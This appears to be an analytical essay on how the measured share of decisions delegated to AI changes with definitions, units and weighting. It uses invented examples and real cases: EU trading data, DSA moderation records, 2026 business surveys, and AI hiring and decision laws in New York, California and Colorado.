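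The count depends most on which effects qualify as significant. There was only one job, so at most one of the 990 would have got it if the manager had read every application. An analyst who counts only applicants who lost the job because of the AI would find that the shortlist significantly affected one person or nobody, while an analyst who counts losing the chance of an interview would find that it affected all 990. The second reading seems better for counting delegated decisions, because an AI system still makes a decision when it correctly rejects a weak applicant.

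Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent across many realistic cases. The problem extends beyond the EU because many other jurisdictions have similar default prohibitions, according to the legal review site Jotwell. Two years after their article, the SCHUFA ruling treated a credit score as a decision in its own right if a lender draws strongly on it. This helps with scores but leaves open whether to count the lender's later refusal as a second decision or as part of the first.

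An employer could avoid much of the difficulty by reporting the stages separately. It could say, for example, that AI rejected 990 of the 999 unsuccessful applicants and that a manager chose the person hired. This would answer both an applicant's question about whether anyone read her form and a director's question about who picks the staff, while a single percentage can answer only one of them.

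### A letter that was not a decision

All of these counts assume that somebody or something made a decision. Two of the three judges in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018) held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. After speaking to both men, a tax officer typed some details into a template system, which produced a letter. The letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer sent it without reading it. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid the full sum on time. The office later said that it had issued the letter in error, and agreed to cancel only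 a small part of the interest.

The majority agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He didn't think he had the authority to cancel so much, although he did. Pintarich lost, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success, according to the Tax Institute (2018).

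Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He argued that an agency shouldn't be able to disown a letter because it differed from what its officer thought. He also warned that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk.

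The two approaches would give very different AI shares. Suppose an agency processes 10,000 claims a year and leaves 9,000 of them entirely to software. If every decision needs a human mental process, the agency made only 1,000 decisions and the AI share is zero, because the 9,000 software outcomes are excluded from the total as well as from the AI count. If outcomes that the public would recognise as decisions count, there were 10,000 and the AI share could be 90%.

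The majority applied a general description of decision-making to one power in tax law. The system filled in a template without using AI, and the officer never meant it to settle the interest. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that AI can't make decisions. Australian legislation can also provide that a computer's output counts as an agency's decision, as does a business names law that Kerr cites.

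The majority's reasoning is a bigger problem for people who count sign-offs, since a clerk who presses "approve all" has arguably reached no conclusion about any of the files. Kerr's approach is closer to the narrow definition of delegation, because he would have held the officer to a letter the officer had never read.

### Weighting by number, money, reversibility and people

After choosing a unit, an analyst still has to decide whether every decision should count equally. Suppose a town council makes 1,000 decisions in a year. An AI system renews 920 parking permits and orders contractors to cut down 40 diseased trees. Councillors approve 40 changes to bus services, which they can reverse in the next timetable.

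| Decisions | Who decides | Number | Cost of each | People affected by each | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | AI | 920 | £50 | 1 | Yes |
| Felling trees | AI | 40 | £600 | 25 | No |
| Bus services | Councillors | 40 | £20,000 | 200 | Yes |

The AI share is 96% by number, about 8% by money and about 19% by people affected. If the council counts only decisions it can't reverse, the AI share is 100%, because those are all about trees.

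Counting by number suits questions about workload, since 920 permits take a lot of staff time. It is also the method most sensitive to what counts as one decision. If the council renews permits monthly instead of yearly, the number of permit decisions rises to 11,040 and the AI share to 99.6%, even though the same cars park in the same streets.

Weighting by money is less sensitive to how decisions are split, because amounts add up. Twelve monthly renewals at about £4 weigh the same as one yearly renewal at £50. Splitting a decision leaves the delegated share unchanged if the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole and the same decision-maker settles every part. This is a strong argument for weighting by money wherever decisions have prices.

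Many decisions don't have a price, however. A refused loan moves no money, and neither does a rejected job application. In the June study, Anthropic estimated the value of coding sessions from what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, a change that a plain count of sessions would miss. But the estimates are coarse, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare tasks. A freelance price also measures the cost of doing the work, which can be very different from the harm a bad decision does. For example, a freelancer would charge little to delete a database, even though deleting the wrong one could do serious damage.

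Weighting decisions by reversibility comes closer to what people worry about when they delegate. About 0.8% of the tool calls sampled in Anthropic's February study, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Counting only those would exclude the other 990,000 and could make the AI share much higher or lower.

A yes-or-no label is also too crude, because nearly anything can be undone eventually. The council can replace the tree by planting a new one and waiting 40 years. Weighting each decision by how hard it would be to undo, including how long that would take, would be better, although someone would have to estimate this. The weights also depend on what counts as one decision. An agent might make 50 easily reversed edits to a customer list before emailing everyone on it, which is harder to undo.

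Weighting decisions by the number of people affected treats a pensioner who loses her only bus the same as a driver whose permit arrives a day late. Multiplying the number of people by the size of the effect on each would correct for this, but it requires a scale for the effects. In the February study, Claude rated the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10. Anthropic treats these ratings as comparative indicators rather than precise measurements, so they don't justify counting an action rated 6 as six actions rated 1.

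These weights suit different questions, so an average of them would not be useful for any. A council that wants to know where its staff time goes should count decisions. Residents who want to know whether software can do lasting damage without a councillor's agreement should look at the trees. In both cases, the weights should be fixed before anyone calculates the share, because the table above contains figures that could support almost any argument.

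### Decisions that nobody made before

Software can raise the AI share without taking over anything that people used to decide. The editor of a news website chooses ten stories for its front page each day. The company then adds an AI system that picks ten more for each of the site's 50,000 daily readers. That adds 500,000 choices a day, and the AI share goes from zero to 99.998%, though the editor still chooses her ten. Nobody chose stories for individual readers before, because it would have taken thousands of editors.

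It would be misleading to say that AI had taken over nearly all of the editor's decisions. Her influence may still have shrunk if readers now scroll past her choices to their own. An analyst couldn't tell this from the number of decisions she makes, and would need to know which stories people read.

*Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* recommends measuring both the share of tasks that people give to AI and how often they give it tasks. It uses online shopping as an analogy, where share is the percentage of all purchases that people make online and frequency is how often they buy online. If the share is flat but people buy online more often, they must be buying more overall, so online shopping isn't simply replacing trips to the shops. The essay has no AI data, but the same arithmetic applies to tasks given to AI.

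In this invented example, a company starts with an AI share of 10%, and the share then rises to 50% in three different ways:

| | Decisions by people | Decisions by AI | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| AI replaces people | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| AI makes new decisions | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 50% |
| Both make more decisions | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 50% |

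People have given up 400 decisions in the first outcome and none in the second. In the third, they make 600 more than before. If a company published only the 50% figure, its staff couldn't tell whether AI was taking over their work or adding to it.

The third outcome is quite likely where agents ask for approval, because each request gives a person a choice that didn't exist before the agent was used. If an agent takes 40 actions and its user approves every one, an analyst could count 40 new human decisions and report a lower AI share, even though the user had no approvals to give when writing the program alone. It makes more sense to count an approval together with the action it approves, as with automatic checks. The 40 actions then remain 40 decisions, and the definition of delegation determines whether they are attributed to the user or the agent.

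Analysts could also borrow a method from statisticians who measure inflation, who track the price of a fixed basket of goods so that new products don't distort the comparison with last year. An analyst could list the kinds of decision a company made before it brought in AI, and track who makes them. The news website would report that its editor still chooses all ten front-page stories, and would list the 500,000 personal recommendations separately. Like any basket of goods, the list would go out of date. If the website dropped its front page, the decisions on the list would disappear, and the analyst would have to start a new list in which AI made nearly all the choices.

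## How far the measured share moves when only the definition changes

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications in a year and handles them in four ways:

| Group | Who does what | Applications | Average request | Total requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule refusals | A fixed rule that managers wrote refuses the applicant | 1,000 | $4,000 | $4.0m |
| Automatic decisions | An AI system approves or refuses, inside limits that managers set | 4,500 | $3,000 | $13.5m |
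| Signed recommendations | The AI recommends, and a loan officer signs the decision | 4,000 | $20,000 | $80.0m |
| Officers' own decisions | An officer decides without a recommendation | 500 | $100,000 | $50.0m |
| All | | 10,000 | $14,750 | $147.5m |

The officers follow 97% of the recommendations. When they judge a random sample of the same kind of file without seeing the recommendation, their decisions match the AI's 85% of the time. The money columns show the amounts people requested, so that refusals count too.

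The AI share then depends on what the analyst counts as delegated:

| What counts as delegated | Applications counted | Share by number | Share by money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything nobody signed | 1,000 + 4,500 | 55% | 11.9% |
| The same, without the fixed rule | 4,500 | 45% | 9.2% |
| Nothing, because people set the limits and sign the rest | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Everything nobody signed, plus every signed recommendation | 5,500 + 4,000 | 95% | 66.1% |
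| Everything nobody signed, plus the signed decisions that the AI changed | 5,500 + 480 | 59.8% | 18.4% |

The lender does exactly the same thing in every row.

Weighting by money lowers every nonzero share, because this lender gives the AI its small loans. Applications that nobody signs average about $3,200, and the others average about $28,900. Most real lenders probably do something similar, so the share by number of applications will usually be higher than the share by money.

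The fixed rule accounts for ten points of the 55% but less than three points of the 11.9%. Software applies this rule to refuse applicants without using AI, so strictly the 55% is the share of automated decisions and the share of AI decisions is 45%. The lender's records may not distinguish these refusals from AI decisions, since both leave no name in the approval field.

The zero depends on judging both that the automatic decisions belong to the managers who set the limits and that the officers' signatures represent real decisions. An analyst could accept the first judgement but consider the signatures a formality. Only the signed recommendations would then count as delegated to the AI, making its share 40% by number and 54% by money.

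The 95% figure is slightly too high even if the officers never read a file, because they rejected 120 of the recommendations (3%), and the AI didn't decide those cases. If those cases aren't counted as delegated, the share is 93.8% by number and 64.5% by money.

### What the estimate of changed decisions assumes

The last row of the table uses the blind trial. Agreement with the AI is 12 points lower there, so the AI seems to change 12% of the signed decisions:

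(0.97 − 0.85) × 4,000 = 480

Adding these 480 to the 5,500 unsigned decisions gives 5,980, or 59.8%. At $20,000 each, they raise the dollar value from $17.5 million to $27.1 million, or 18.4% of the total.

This seemingly sensible compromise between 55% and 95% depends on several assumptions, including that no officer reacts against the AI. If the recommendations moved 560 decisions towards the AI's answer and 80 away from it, the difference would still be 480, but the AI would have changed 640 decisions. The final decision would match the AI's answer in 560 of those, for a share of 60.6%.

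The money figure also assumes that the 480 loans are of average size. Officers may defer more on small loans, where a mistake costs little, or on large ones, where the files are complicated. If the 480 loans averaged $5,000, the share by money would be 13.5%, and if they averaged $60,000, it would be 31.4%. The lender could check this by comparing blind and informed decisions at each loan size.

Sampling error matters less than the choice of definition. If the officers judged 200 files blind, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between about 80% and 90%. The AI would then have changed between 280 and 680 decisions, and the share would be between 57.8% and 61.8%. Testing 2,000 files instead of 200 would narrow that four-point range, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between a definition that gives 0% and one that gives 95%.

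The count depends most on the assumption that the AI settled only the decisions it changed. Officers would have made the same decision without the AI in about 3,400 of the 4,000 cases, but they may have signed those files unread. So 480 is close to the minimum number of signed decisions that the AI settled, and the maximum is 3,880, the number of cases in which officers followed the AI.

Planted bad loans could help narrow this down. If they suggested that officers really read half the files they approve, the analyst could count half of the 3,880, and the AI share would be 74.4% by number and 38.2% by money. (This treats the officers as equally careful with large and small loans, which they may not be.)

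The choice of definition can also determine whether the lender appears to be delegating more decisions or fewer. Suppose that next year the lender drops the signature for 1,000 of the applications that officers used to sign. For another 1,000, it switches off the recommendation and has officers decide alone. The AI share rises from 55% to 65% if only decisions that nobody signed count, but falls from 95% to 85% if signed recommendations count too.

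### High-frequency trading in Europe

European regulators faced this problem with real data before companies used AI agents. In high-frequency trading, computer programs may place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues at ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, tried to measure how much of it there was in *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014). Their data covered 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013 and included about 10.5 million trades.

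Two methods of measuring high-frequency trading were applied to the same data. The first counts everything traded by the 20 groups of firms, out of 394, whose main business was high-frequency trading. The second counts all of a firm's trading in a stock if the quickest tenth of its order changes and cancellations in that stock take less than 100 milliseconds.

| Share of | By main business | By speed |
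|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Choosing both the method and the unit can therefore move the answer from 24% to 76%.

Most of the gap between the methods comes from investment banks, which trade quickly in some stocks but don't specialise in fast trading. The specialists' 24% of value includes about 5 points that fail the speed test. The test adds 22 points from banks and 2 from other firms. So the totals differ by 19 points, but the methods classify about 29% of the value differently. Two definitions could produce the same total while counting many different trades.

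Bouveret and colleagues treat the business method's figure as a lower bound, because it misses fast trading by banks, and the speed method's figure as an upper bound, because it can include slow orders that a bank places for clients in the same stock. This is reasonable for the whole sample but fails on the Milan exchange, where the business method gives 25% and the speed method gives 20%.

The definition also changes how the exchanges rank. Milan had more high-frequency trading than Paris (21%) or the Spanish exchange (0%) when firms were classified by their main business, but less than either when trading was classified by speed, which put Paris at 45% and the Spanish exchange at 32%. The Spanish figure was zero under the first definition because no specialist firm was a direct member of that exchange, so it doesn't show how fast people traded there.

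The speed method's 100-millisecond cut-off is also a choice. The measured share of value traded is 37% with a limit of 50 milliseconds and 60% with a limit of 500. Anthropic's automation index requires a similar choice of cut-off, but its scale lacks a proper unit of measurement like the millisecond.

The two methods disagreed about the direction of a change. A German law on high-frequency trading came into force on 15 May 2013, midway through the period studied. On Deutsche Börse, high-frequency trading's share of the value traded then fell from 23% to 19% when measured by main business, but rose from 34% to 36% when measured by speed. The choice of method could therefore make the law look like a success or a failure, though a few weeks of trading can't establish what it did, and Bouveret and colleagues saw no clear pattern.

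These figures describe one month in 2013, and high-frequency trading is not the same as AI making investment decisions. The EU's later legal definition, in MiFID II, combines features that neither method tests fully: equipment that minimises delays, a system that handles individual orders without human intervention, and a high rate of messages. National supervisors have still differed in how they apply the rules, and Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that ESMA issued new guidance in areas where their practices had diverged, including on what counts as algorithmic trading.

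Newer official work divides the market in other ways. According to The TRADE's *ESMA launches call for evidence as 'concerns' around European equity market structure*, ESMA has analysed transactions from 2022 to 2025 by criteria including whether they took place on or off an exchange's order book. France's financial regulator, the AMF, looked at the time of day and found that high-frequency traders still predominate during continuous trading in French shares, while banks account for most of the turnover at the close.

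The closing phase makes up about a third of turnover in the largest French stocks, so leaving it out could change a headline figure considerably. If high-frequency traders had, say, 60% of continuous trading and 20% of the closing phase, their share would be 60% under a definition that covers only continuous trading and about 47% under one that covers the whole day.

### The EU's record of moderation decisions

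The EU has a much larger record of decisions, in which each entry is already labelled for automation. Each time an online platform restricts content, for example by removing a post, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to submit its reasons to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes the database as a live source of raw data that outsiders can analyse, unlike the summary reports that platforms write.

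Platforms label each decision as fully automated, partly automated or not automated. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that a separate field records whether software detected the content. Together, the two fields show whether a moderator or software alone removed a post that software had detected. Few companies publish this much detail about their own decisions.

Even with the labels, the analyst must choose which removals to count as delegated. For example, a hypothetical platform removes 1,000 posts and labels 300 removals as fully automated, 500 as partly automated and 200 as not automated. Software detected 900 of the posts.

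| What counts as delegated | AI share |
|---|---|
| Fully automated removals | 30% |
| Fully automated, plus half of each partly automated removal | 55% |
| Fully and partly automated removals | 80% |
| Every removal that began with automated detection | 90% |

This assumes all the software is AI, although some of it might only match posts against a list of banned images. The 90% is hard to defend as a share of decisions, because a moderator may have thought carefully about what the software found. The 80% is hard to assess without knowing what "partly" means. A moderator might have judged the post herself with a score on the screen, or clicked to confirm what the software had already done.

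Platforms don't seem to use the labels consistently. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no decisions as fully automated in the database. They therefore appeared to use full automation either a great deal or not at all, depending on the official source.

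One possible explanation is that staff filling in the database treated a process as only partly automated if people had any role in it, such as checking a sample of removals afterwards. If the invented platform classified its removals that way, its fully automated share would drop from 30% to zero, but the combined share would stay at 80%. The combined share would then be better for comparing platforms.

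But that wouldn't solve every case. The review also describes a platform whose transparency reports indicated some automation but whose database entries showed none. Any share calculated from those entries would be zero, no matter how the analyst counted partly automated decisions.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that platforms were already filling in the fields differently in the database's first months. Only 3 of the 16 very large platforms it examined filled in the optional field for the content's language. Analysts can see when the language is missing, but every entry has an answer about automation, so they can add up those answers without noticing that platforms mean different things by them.

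Adding up entries from all platforms also gives the most weight to those that submit the most. If one platform supplied half of all entries and changed its label from "fully" to "partly", the EU-wide share of fully automated decisions could fall by 50 percentage points even if no platform changed how it moderates.

The choice of denominator may matter even more. The database covers only restrictions, so it omits posts that a platform checked and left up. Suppose the invented platform's software scanned a million posts, and no person looked at the 999,000 that stayed up. Counting those 999,000 as decisions would raise the fully automated share from 30% to 99.9%. A user whose post was removed would probably care about the 30%, while someone worried about harmful posts going unnoticed would care about the 999,000 that stayed up.

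### Business surveys in 2026

Surveys of businesses depend even more on wording, because respondents have to decide what the question means. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) reported in December that 41% of organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. A month earlier, Sostav.ru's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026) reported that 10% of companies let AI agents make decisions without human involvement, citing a survey by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian technology company.

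Other surveys fall between those two or well above them. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey by the technology site VentureBeat about letting agents change live software. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives more detail on the December survey EY ran with Oxford Economics and on a smaller EY poll in the United States.

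| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | Over 1,300 executives in 25 countries | Agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's agreement | 10% |
| EY, global | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Agents can sign and execute contracts | 19% |
| EY, global | The same | Agents can initiate financial transactions | 21% |
| VentureBeat | 140 readers and panel members who chose to take part | Some low-risk agents already change live software without human validation | 27% |
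| EY, global | As above | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | AI acts within defined rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes without human approval | 54% to 59%, by type of AI |
| EY, United States | Agent users among 202 senior AI decision-makers at large listed companies | Some systems work without real-time human involvement | 85% |

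The respondents differ in country, job and size of company, so wording can't explain the whole range from 10% to 85%. But the questions further down the table are easier to answer "yes" to. TCS's figure excludes companies that let agents decide freely in only one function, while in EY's American poll a company could count if it had just one system that staff review the next morning.

Comparisons within a survey are more reliable because the respondents stay the same. In EY's global survey, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material decisions, but only about half as many let them initiate a payment or sign a contract. The general question may include decisions that involve neither, such as changing prices. Some respondents may also say yes to a general question but hesitate over a more specific one.

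VentureBeat's survey shows most clearly how answers to one question can produce different percentages. Of all 140 respondents, 27% said their organisations already allowed some changes to live software without human validation, 20% were working towards it within a year, and 16% didn't deploy autonomous agents. Excluding the organisations without such agents raises the 27% to 32%. Also counting those still working towards it raises the share to 56%, the figure in VentureBeat's headline.

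According to that headline, trust in agents had fallen from 75% in July to 56% in August. The figure combines organisations that already allow agents to make unreviewed changes with those that plan to, so it could have fallen without any company withdrawing permission. If 32% of the organisations with agents already allowed such changes in July, a drop from 43% to 24% in the share planning to allow them would account for the whole fall. Plumb does report that the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%, so opinion may well have shifted, but each survey drew on a separate group of volunteers.

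EY's global survey shows a similar gap. EY asked organisations whether they would be willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval. Among the 6% with what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", 54% were willing, compared with 33% of the rest. That is about 34% overall, well above the 21% whose agents can initiate transactions now. A person may still have to approve a payment that an agent initiates, so the share whose agents can complete one alone could be lower still.

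The Vanson Bourne question combines two of the disputed definitions. Its 54% to 59% includes both companies whose AI acts within defined rules and companies whose AI finishes a process without approval, because the question joins the two with "or". The prior-decision view would exclude the first group but not necessarily the second. Separate figures would have let readers on either side of that argument use the survey.

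EY's American figure also changes with the base. The 85% is a share of only the companies that use agentic AI, which were 91% of those polled. As a share of all companies polled, the figure is about 77%.

When a survey questions individuals, the share can also depend on how often someone must delegate to be counted. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and technology professionals. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports that 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention, so at most 37% do so more often than rarely. Counting "rarely" as delegation would give a higher share, but Stack Overflow would have to separate "rarely" from "never" to show how much higher.

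EY (2026) also surveyed more than 18,000 members of the public in 23 markets, and 16% reported using AI systems that act without human intervention. An EY executive described this as a growing minority "already delegating decisions to AI". The 16% may include people who let an agent choose and buy a holiday as well as people who own a robot vacuum cleaner. Comparing this figure with the 41% from EY's business survey doesn't show that companies trust AI more than consumers do.

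The invented lender would have trouble answering these questions consistently. It could say yes to Vanson Bourne and to EY's American poll, because its AI decides 4,500 applications within set limits. It would have to say no to TCS if it used agents only in lending. Its answer to EY's global survey would depend on whether a manager considered a $3,000 loan a material decision.

None of those answers would change if the AI decided 45 applications a year instead of 4,500. If all organisations in EY's survey made the same number of material decisions, and the 41% each let agents make 1% of theirs, agents would make about 0.4% of the total. If the 41% let agents make half, the share would be about 20%.

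## What happens when those who report the number have an interest in it

The business leaders who answered EY's survey had little to lose by saying that AI agents made decisions at their organisations. A lender that classifies its own decisions has a reason to count fewer of them as delegated if it must report those to a regulator and each one brings extra duties, such as warning the applicant or offering a human appeal.

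Suppose a new law imposes such duties on every credit decision that nobody signed. The invented lender has 5,500 of these a year, and its AI makes 4,500 of them. The lender could have its officers review those 4,500 properly, which would take 750 hours at ten minutes a file, or just click "confirm", which would take under four hours at three seconds a file. The reported share falls from 55% to 10% either way, but if the officers only click, the AI still decides all 4,500 cases.

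A researcher who noticed the clicks could switch to a better measure right away, but a regulator has to amend the rule first, and the lender can then adjust its paperwork again.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The statute, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, covers software whose score, classification or recommendation serves "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Most people would probably say a ranking substantially assists a recruiter who reads it before choosing whom to interview.

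The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, adopted a much narrower reading. Under its final rule (DCWP (2023) published the text in April of that year), the phrase applies only if an employer does at least one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

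Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, noted that employers can apparently use a tool in any other way without an audit.

The condition about weight is easy to avoid. Suppose an employer's scoring sheet gives 40% to an AI score, 30% to an interview and 30% to a CV. The law applies because the AI score has the most weight. If the vendor splits its score into "skills" and "fit", at 20% each, the software still contributes 40% of the total, but neither score outweighs the interview, so on a literal reading the law no longer applies.

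Honest weights can mislead too, because a criterion's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. Suppose the AI score and the interview each count for half, and the two are uncorrelated. The AI scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The interviewers give nearly everyone a similar mark, so theirs have a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the totals is then

0.5² × 20² + 0.5² × 5² = 100 + 6.25

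and the AI accounts for about 94% of it. The employer could truthfully say that it gives the tool no more weight than the interview.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 published audits (under 5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (just over 3%). ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* cites studies suggesting that about 75% of large companies use AI hiring tools. If that share held for these 391 employers, about 293 used such a tool, and only 6% of those published an audit.

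The other 275 did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might have no tool, might use one in a way that falls outside the rule, or might be ignoring its duties, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and attribute it to employers' discretion over whether their systems are in scope.

That discretion may also skew the published audits. Nearly all of them reported an impact factor above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. (If a tool selects 40% of men and 32% of women, the factor is 0.8.) An employer with a worse result could decide that the law doesn't apply to it and leave its audit unpublished. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no duties on an employer whose audit finds a disparity, so fear of having to fix the tool under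 this law can't explain why employers don't publish. Fear of bad publicity or of lawsuits under other laws seems a likelier reason.

Complaints were a weak check. Law360 explained that applicants cannot know about a tool unless the employer tells them, and reported at the time that no whistleblowers had come forward.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit found limited proactive enforcement and poor handling of complaints, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes its conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". DCWP and the state's auditors applied the law to the same 32 companies and reached very different counts.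 DCWP had found one problem, while the auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of those instances may have involved the same company.

DCWP has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Better inspections should catch more missing notices, but they won't reveal much about employers that have decided, without telling anyone, that the law doesn't cover them. The city could require any employer that uses a hiring tool but thinks the law doesn't apply to file a short statement explaining why, which inspectors could then check.

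### California's change of wording

California's privacy regulator formally proposed rules on automated decision-making technology in November 2024. The draft covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, for example by producing a score that a reviewer treated as a key factor. The regulator revised the rules significantly in spring 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The final text covers only technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making.

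Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses an AI system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These rules apply from 1 January 2027.

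For the invented lender, the wording changes how many applications are covered. The first draft would have covered about 95% of them, assuming that officers treat the AI's recommendation as a key factor. The final text also covers 95% if the officers' reviews don't meet the three requirements, but only 55% if they do. The 4,000 applicants whose decisions officers sign therefore lose protection only if the officers properly review their files.

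The California Privacy Protection Agency had good reasons to narrow its draft. The ballot measure behind its mandate called for protecting privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation", and CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, quoted that passage in its objections. The agency acknowledged effects on small businesses, jobs and the state's competitiveness in its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also urged caution.

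The duties are also demanding. A covered business must explain the tool beforehand and, with some exceptions, offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. If those duties applied to every score consulted, people would receive many notices about decisions that a person had made carefully. The narrow wording also rewards a business for employing a competent reviewer, which the broad draft did not do if the score remained a key factor.

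The California Privacy Protection Agency simplified its rules by removing references to artificial intelligence, which probably made them harder to evade. A commenter worried that companies would claim their algorithms were "actually AI and therefore exempt". The agency replied that the rules cover any technology that replaces human decision-making, so a company gains nothing by relabeling its software.

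One critic of the final text, a legislative advocate for the California Federation of Labor Unions, warned in IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* that these tools can "completely outsource human decision-making with little to no oversight". The rules cover an employer that does this openly, but they are weaker against one that trains a reviewer for an afternoon, gives her written authority to change anything and sends her 400 files a day. The employer can prove her knowledge and authority with a certificate and a job description, but it is much harder to check whether she analyses the files.

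### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that they assisted the decision and could alter its outcome. The Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, the state repealed the Act and replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

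The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a de minimis (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. In *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA objected that this threshold is far lower than California's.

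In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two ways to interpret "de minimis". Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling or incidental. Under Standard 2, it is de minimis if it isn't a "substantial factor", a phrase taken from the repealed Act. The law firm blog Byte Back (2026) judged that Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to argue that a tool is out of scope. The department's October draft adopted Standard 2.

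Both standards contain a presumption absent in New York and California. The state presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed it or received information it had screened, and the decision was consistent with it. The company can then rebut the presumption with evidence. An employer that publishes nothing and keeps no records therefore gains less from its silence than it would in New York.

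Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the tool, so a more accurate tool looks more influential. For example, the invented lender's officers followed 3,880 recommendations. The blind trial suggests that they would have given the same answer without the AI in about 3,400 of those cases, but the presumption would cover all 3,880.

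That would be a serious flaw in a measure of influence, but a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence. Only the lender has any, and its officers may have signed many of those 3,400 files without reading them.

The choice of evidence seems more important. One example of evidence under Standard 1 was a record of the decision-maker's own judgement from before she saw the output, which is hard to fake convincingly. Suppose an officer types "approve" on every file to save time, and the AI then recommends approving 70% of them. Her first judgement differs from the AI's answer on the other 30%, and the log shows her switching to the AI's answer almost every time. Under Standard 2, the evidence is instead an independent review of other substantial information that is consistent with the outcome, along with authority and expertise. An officer with a payslip open on her screen could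 appear to meet most of that standard.

Standard 2 has a practical argument in its favour, though. If officers must decide every loan before they see the AI's answer, the lender saves little time by using the AI. The lender could get much of the benefit by asking for a prior judgement on a random 200 of the 4,000 files (one in 20).

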